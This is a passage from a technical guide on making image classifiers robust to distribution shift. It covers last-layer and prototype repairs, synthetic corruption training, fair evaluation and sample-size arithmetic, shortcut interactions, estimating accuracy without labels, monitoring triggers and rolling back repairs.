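The distortion model was a network with about 250 parameters, fewer than the image's 784 pixels. Sutskever and colleagues stress that the approach can work only if a single image determines the parameters, and they call the results preliminary. A more flexible distortion could turn almost any digit into any other, so the image would no longer identify x.

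When many unlabelled images are available, one can correct their features together. Khan, Syed and Bukhari (2026), in *Technical Note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry*, measure how strongly the class probabilities respond to small changes in each direction of feature space. They then apply one matrix to the features of a batch, chosen to bring these responses closer to those for clean images. With noisy images and a ResNet-50, the gain was largest at severity 3 (4.3 points) and fell to 1.2 points at severity 5, where they suspect the noise has destroyed the signal.

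The size of the benefit is uncertain. In Khan and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10-C, CLIP gains 3.3 points, and in a second comparison it gains 0.3, although it starts from 78.7% in both. They warn that the two comparisons used different versions of the ResNet-50, but that can't explain the difference for CLIP.

Whitening is a simpler correction that rescales the features so that they vary equally in all directions. In their tests, it lowered accuracy by 19 points for the ResNet-50, 42 for CLIP and 51 for a DINOv3 network. It amplifies directions in which the features barely vary, and these may be mostly noise.

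### Prototypes adjusted to each image

A prototype can also depend on the image being classified, called the query. Karania and Maul pass the frozen features of the query and all the labelled examples through a small two-layer transformer, which can adjust each feature vector in response to the others. The method then averages the adjusted examples in each class and assigns the adjusted query to the class with the nearest average. The transformer learned to do this on ImageNet photographs, and nothing is trained on the new data.

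They tested the method on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with brightness, contrast and noise all altered in both the examples and the queries. Its accuracy was 0.26 points lower than that of ordinary prototypes at severity 3, but 0.75 points higher at severity 4 and 1.02 points higher at severity 5. All five training runs showed a gain at the two highest severities. When only brightness and contrast were altered, ordinary prototypes mostly did as well or better. When only noise was altered, there was little difference.

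These tests had five examples per class. With one example and no added corruption, the method raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 62.1% to 64.2%, but it gained only 0.2 points on birds and lost 0.2 on skin lesions. It therefore doesn't help in every case where ordinary prototypes are poor, since they get only 28.4% on skin lesions. Its one-point gain under severe corruption is also small compared with what the other repairs can achieve, so it is not a good first choice.

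### Making distorted examples from clean ones

Someone who can imitate the distortion in software may not need to collect distorted examples, because they can distort the clean labelled images they already have and keep the labels. Wang tested this in the experiment with the partly noisy CIFAR-100 pool. The method estimates the type and severity of the corruption from the unlabelled images, applies the estimated corruption to the labelled ones, and trains the last block of the network and the classifier on both the clean and corrupted versions.

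The imitation has to be close. These are accuracies on corrupted images of the classes that had labels:

| Corruption applied to the labelled images | Noisy pool | Foggy pool |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated type and severity | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| Random type for each image, highest severity | 48.0 | 33.2 |
| Random type and severity for each image | 34.5 | 17.6 |
| Right type, lowest severity | 2.3 | not tested |
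| Blur only | 0.0 | not tested |

Training on one wrong corruption did not help, but training on a random mixture of 18 strong corruptions recovered most of the gain on the noisy pool. A mixture is a reasonable fallback when the distortion is hard to identify. The results also suggest that the noisy images still contained information about their classes, since the right training made well over half of them recognisable. Each figure comes from a single run.

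The method worked poorly on a corruption missing from its library. For glass blur on CIFAR-100, the closest match was a slight change in brightness, and accuracy on the corrupted images stayed at 2.6%. Fitting a new artificial distortion to the pool raised accuracy only to 4.6%, although the same step raised it from 0% to 47.8% on a set of bird photographs. It is hard to judge by eye how well an artificial distortion imitates a real one, so even someone who trains only on artificial distortions needs some labeled images with real distortions to test the result.

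## Checking a repair before and after release

Labelled images from the new conditions are usually scarce, so it is tempting to use the same few to fit a repair, choose its settings and report its accuracy. The reported accuracy will then be too high. A fair test takes more planning:

1. Divide the labelled OOD images into three parts, for fitting, for choosing settings and for the final test. Keep all images from one patient, camera or day in the same part.
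2. Fit the repair several times, on different random draws of the fitting images, and report the spread as well as the average.
3. Measure ID accuracy before and after the repair on the same ID images, and report it beside OOD accuracy, because a repair can lower it.
4. Test the repaired network on at least one shift that played no part in fitting it or choosing its settings.
5. Use the final test images only once, after making every choice.

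The random draws matter most when there are few examples, since a single unusual photograph of a baby reduced one-shot accuracy on that class to 6%. Suppose five draws give accuracies of 70%, 74%, 78%, 80% and 83%. The mean is 77% and the standard deviation is about 5 points, and a larger test set would not shrink that spread. The mean is the right figure for comparing methods, but anyone about to release one of the five heads needs that head's accuracy.

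*BIRD* (2025) offers an example of the fourth step. Its networks learned robustness from other networks trained on 15 corruptions, and the test used four more, one from each category. The training and test corruptions are less distinct than they look, because the test included speckle noise and the training included three other kinds of noise. Leaving a whole category out of training would make the test stricter.

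### Why choosing settings counts as using labels

If 20 heads trained with different penalties and learning rates all have a true accuracy of 80%, their scores on 100 OOD images will vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 87.5% on average, even though that head is no better than the others. Real heads share many of their errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but measuring it requires testing the chosen head on fresh images.

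A separate test set removes the inflation, but the labels used for choosing still count as part of the method. Fitting a last layer is also a choice among candidates, from an infinite number instead of 20. A method that fits on one image per class and picks its settings on 500 labelled OOD images has used all of those images, so someone who has only one image per class can't expect the same result.

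### How many test images are enough

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% accuracy, 100 images give a margin of 7.8 points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,540 images.

Comparing two networks on separate samples takes more, because both accuracies are uncertain. The standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), so for a measured gain of 2 points to be distinguishable from zero, each sample needs

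n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 3,100

Even this is optimistic for planning, because when the true gain is exactly 2 points, the measured gain falls below 2 about half the time. Detecting a true 2-point gain in 80% of experiments takes about 6,300 images in each sample.

Testing both networks on the same images needs fewer, because an image that is hard for both no longer adds noise to the comparison. Let b be the share of images that only the new network gets right, and c the share that only the old one gets right. The gain is b − c, and the number of images needed is

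n = (1.96/0.02)² × (b + c − (b − c)²)

| Only the new network is right | Only the old network is right | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 380 |
| 6% | 4% | 960 |
| 16.4% | 14.4% | 2,950 |

The last row is for networks with accuracies of 82% and 80% whose errors are unrelated. Two heads on the same extractor usually share many errors, so the first two rows are more realistic for last-layer retraining.

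Images on which both networks predict the same class don't affect the difference in accuracy, so they don't need labels. In a two-class task, the second row of the table therefore requires about 96 labels instead of 960. If the new network is right on 58 of those images and the old one on 38, the lead of 20 just exceeds the margin of 1.96 × √96, or 19.2. This measures the gain but not the overall accuracy of either network.

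Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downwards when the groups are small, because it is the lowest of several noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of four groups, and each group is tested with 100 images, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 76% on average.

### Repairs that fail at another strength

A network that withstands one strength of a shift may fail at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve generalisation. For each method, they took the three runs out of 20 that did best at step 4 and followed them to steps 5 and 6:

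| Method | Small network, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | ResNet-50, step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.8 | 47.7 | 26.5 | 97.4 | 84.0 | 54.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.7 | 57.7 | 35.7 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 76.5 |
| Mixup | 93.2 | 84.1 | 69.2 | 85.4 | 49.2 | 26.6 |

(Spectral decoupling penalises large class scores, and Mixup trains on blends of two images.)

Some decline is inevitable because more noise hides more of the digit, so the differences between methods are more informative. With a ResNet-50, ordinary training and spectral decoupling are 0.4 points apart at step 4 and 21.7 at step 6. Mixup is the best of the three on the small network and the worst on the ResNet-50. Maps of which pixels mattered suggest that these differences arise because some networks relied on small local details that noise soon destroys, while others relied more on the digit's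 overall shape.

Robustness to a strong shift doesn't guarantee robustness to a mild one. Adding very noisy digits to the training data helped at all milder noise levels, but adding strongly rotated digits did not reliably help with small rotations and sometimes did harm. The same researchers also fitted last layers to frozen CLIP features, using only clean digits. On clean digits, these classifiers matched networks trained from scratch, but the ResNet-50 version fell more than 40 points behind at the lowest noise level.

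Rankings also change with strength in a later test made of realistic computer-generated images. For *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to apply 14 changes, such as snow or a painting style, at five strengths, and tested more than 40 classifiers. As the painting style got stronger, a standard vision transformer went from performing better than the other architectures to performing worse. Errors increased gradually with snow, but with a cartoon style most errors appeared at about the same strength. Dünkel and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy at each strength instead of a single average.

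How much of the image the distortion covers also matters. In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025), a method called TENT adapted networks to noisy CIFAR-10 images without labels. Its accuracy hardly changed with the noise level when the noise covered a small region, but collapsed when strong noise covered a large one.

Some gains do grow steadily as distortion becomes more severe. *Later Is Better* (2026) concerns speeding up vision transformers by discarding some patch vectors as they pass through the network. Discarding more of them in later layers, instead of the same number in every layer, raised accuracy by 0.28 points on clean images and by 1.17 points at the highest severity, and the gain grew at each severity in between. Only tests at several severities can show which pattern a repair follows.

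Counting serious failures is a useful addition to these figures. Saxena and colleagues count the distortions that make a model lose more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. One of their models, InternVL3.5-4B, lost that much in 13 of 133 settings.

### Repairs that expose another shortcut

Balancing the data on one spurious feature leaves the others in place and can make them more harmful. Suppose the earlier two-feature example has a second spurious feature. In training, the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and spurious features A and B each match it 95% of the time. The fitted weights are 2.20 for the core feature and 2.94 for each spurious feature. Balancing on A alone sets A's weight to zero and leaves the other two weights unchanged.

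| Last layer | Only A conflicts with the label | Only B conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Balanced on A | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced on A and B | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Feature B has the same weight as before, but feature A used to cancel it whenever the two disagreed. Without A, B always outweighs the core feature.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tested for this effect with UrbanCars, a set of composite images. Each shows a car against a background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The task is to tell urban cars from country cars, and in training the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. The last three columns show how many points accuracy falls below ID accuracy when a cue is misleading:

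| Method | Cues labelled | ID accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| New last layer | Background | 97.4 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| New last layer | Object | 97.4 | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| New last layer | Both | 89.7 | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

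(GroupDRO is group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the whole network.)

Labelling one cue for GroupDRO more than doubled the loss from the other, whereas retraining the last layer raised that loss by only 2.4 and 3.8 points. Each figure comes from a few hundred test images at most, so this is weak evidence that last-layer retraining has the same problem. All the repairs reduced the loss when both cues were misleading, so a partial repair was better than none in the worst case.

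ImageNet also contains a shortcut. Many of its training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to every test image lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points. Refitting the last layer on watermarked images reduced the drop to 5.8 points but left the network about as dependent on background and texture as before. Refitting on restyled images, meant to reduce reliance on texture, seemed to strengthen the carton shortcut from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so that difference is three images. The clearer problem on ImageNet is that repairing one shortcut doesn't fix the others.

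One remedy is to fit a separate last layer for each known shortcut and train another classifier to decide how much weight each layer gets. This reduced reliance on all three shortcuts tested and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 points.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *MiMu* that networks trained on images with both informative backgrounds and watermarks handled shifts better than networks trained with backgrounds alone. Removing the watermarks, the weaker cue, would therefore leave the network more dependent on the backgrounds. In *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025) suppress several cues together and report worst-group gains of up to 8%, but their method changes the extractor and needs labels for every cue during training. The final test of any method should vary each plausible cue separately and then all of them together.

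### Estimating accuracy without labels

After release, new inputs arrive without labels. Several methods estimate accuracy from them by comparing them with labelled reference data from the original conditions.

The simplest methods estimate accuracy from confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class. One method subtracts the drop in average confidence from the reference accuracy. If accuracy was 90% on the reference data and average confidence has fallen from 92% to 80%, the estimate is 78%. Another sets a confidence threshold so that the share of reference images above it equals the reference accuracy. If 90% of the reference images have a confidence above 0.7 but only 75% of the new ones do, the estimate is 75%.

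Both fail if the classifier stays confident while making more errors, as the blood-cell classifiers did. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites evidence that confidence-based estimates get worse under natural shifts.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another approach, importance weighting, which gives more weight to reference examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daylight photographs and 70% of dusk photographs. If the share of daylight photographs falls from 80% to 50%, and the rest are taken at dusk, the estimated accuracy falls from 90% to 82.5%.

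When two classifiers give different answers, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error is at least 15%. Agreement proves much less, because both can make the same mistake.

A 2023 method by Rosenfeld and Garg, called Dis², uses disagreement to estimate how bad the error could be. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. If the old data leave room for very different answers on the new inputs, the original classifier could be wrong there. With D for the share of inputs on which the two disagree, the bound is

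error_new ≤ error_old + D_new − D_old + √((n_old + 4n_new) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_old n_new))

The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, provided that the classifier's disagreement with the true labels rises from old inputs to new ones by no more than its disagreement with the critic does (D_new − D_old). For example, if the old error is 5%, the critic disagrees with the classifier on 2% of old inputs and 20% of new ones, there are 10,000 inputs of each kind, and δ = 0.01, then the last term is 3.4 percentage points. The new error is therefore at most 5 + (20 − 2) + 3.4 = 26.4%.

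The critic has to agree on old inputs and disagree on new ones, and these goals conflict where the inputs look alike, which makes the bound too pessimistic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) reduces this problem by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and weighting the disagreement on each new input by the probability that it is new. Inputs that could have come from the old data therefore hardly count.

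They tested the method on ten image benchmarks and one set of text comments. These are the results for networks trained without forcing old and new features to look alike, with the critic working from the class scores:

| Method | Average error of the estimate (points) | Estimates no higher than the true accuracy | Average overestimate when too high (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 | 10% | 11.9 |
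| Confidence threshold | 6.6 | 29% | 8.2 |
| Dis² | 15.3 | 99% | 1.7 |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% | 2.9 |

The confidence threshold comes closest on average, but it overestimates accuracy in 71% of cases. ODD is less exact but overestimates much less often. Its estimates were too high in 7% of cases, although δ was set at 1%. For networks trained to make old and new features alike, 27% were too high. Mishra and Liu explain that such training can make old and new inputs appear to overlap by discarding information the network needs for the new ones.

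For monitoring, the confidence threshold is suited to tracking changes over time, while ODD is better for judging whether accuracy could have fallen below an acceptable level.

### What unlabelled inputs can't reveal

All these estimates assume that the correct label for a given input has not changed. The general form of the ODD bound includes a term for changes in the labelling rule, but Mishra and Liu set it to zero because calculating it would require labels from the new data.

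A better estimator cannot avoid this assumption entirely. Suppose a ten-class classifier has 95% accuracy if nothing changes after release. If the images stay the same but the labels are reversed, as in CIFAR-Flip, its accuracy is at most 5%. The inputs are identical in both cases, so the classifier's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with any critic are too. An estimator that uses only these must return the same number in both cases, and that number must be wrong by at least 45 points in one of them.

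Real changes are usually smaller. A hospital might adopt a new definition of a disease, so that some scans that used to count as negative now count as positive. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested confidence and disagreement estimators mainly for shifts in the inputs, so good benchmark results are weak evidence of how well the estimators work when labels change like this.

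Some of these changes can be detected if we assume that the images within each class stay the same and only the class proportions change, because the mix of inputs then changes too. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled inputs. The predictions can then be corrected by multiplying each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, if a disease rises from 10% of cases to 30%, a predicted probability of 25% becomes 56%, so the predicted class changes without any retraining. If the assumption is wrong, the correction can do harm.

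Labels for the new inputs can show whether a repair works. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies classifiers that return a set of possible classes. It concludes that, without restrictions on the shift, old labels and new inputs are not enough to make those sets reliable for each class, but a sample of new labels is.

### When to label, refit or retrain

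Someone therefore has to label a random sample of inputs at regular intervals, even when signals that don't require labels have not changed. Labelling only the inputs with the least confident predictions would give a misleading estimate of accuracy.

Suppose accuracy was 90% at release and the team labels 200 images a month. The margin of error is 4.2 points, so a result below 85.8% is a reasonable trigger for an alarm. If nothing has changed, each monthly sample has about a 2.5% chance of triggering it, or a 26% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Requiring a second low sample before acting reduces the yearly chance to less than 1%. If accuracy has fallen to 80%, each sample has about a 98% chance of triggering the alarm, but if it has fallen only to 85%, the chance is about 60%.

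A class that makes up 1% of inputs will have about two images in such a sample. Finding 100 images of that class to check it separately means searching through about 10,000 inputs.

The following rules are a reasonable starting point, with limits that depend on how costly errors are:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy falls, the class mix changes, someone replaces equipment, or a regular check is due | Label a random sample |
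| Two samples in a row are below the limit | Refit the last layer on new labels and run the full test |
| Tuning other layers beats the new last layer by more than the margin of error on the same images | Tune those layers, or retrain the whole network if no single block is enough |
| No repair brings accuracy above the limit | Stop using the classifier on these inputs, check the labels and collect more |

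If the labels have only become noisier, a classifier has nothing new to learn. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a flexible classifier retrained on a few of these labels may fit the noise. In that case, measuring the new accuracy is more useful than changing the model.

Refitting can also undo an earlier repair. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) started with a CelebA network trained with GroupDRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%. They froze its extractor and fitted a new last layer to the original unbalanced data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% they got with an ordinarily trained extractor. A team that refits every month on whatever labelled data has arrived could cause the same loss without noticing, because average accuracy might even rise.

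Deng and colleagues made the extractor more resistant by adding a training penalty on the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair label. This raised worst-group accuracy after the biased refit to 64.1%, still far below 86.3%. Every refit therefore still requires balanced groups and a check of worst-group accuracy.

### Rolling back

A new last layer is easy to roll back because the feature extractor stays the same. Each saved version should include the layer's weights W and biases b, the feature scaling, any normalisation statistics, the list of classes and the decision thresholds, because the layer may fail if any of these changes.

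Before switching, the team can run the old and new heads side by side on live inputs, which adds only one matrix multiplication per image. They then label a random sample of the images on which the heads disagree and switch only if the new head is ahead by more than the margin. They should decide beforehand what would make them switch back, such as a two-point fall in ID accuracy or any group dropping below its limit, and label enough images to detect such changes.

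Retraining the whole network makes a repair harder to undo. It changes the features, so heads, probes and prototypes fitted to the old ones no longer work, and the team has to restore the extractor and everything built on it together.

Going back to the old version also brings back the fault that prompted the repair. This is harmless if the cause is gone, for example because someone has cleaned the lens. Otherwise, it is safer to send the affected images to a person until a better repair is ready.
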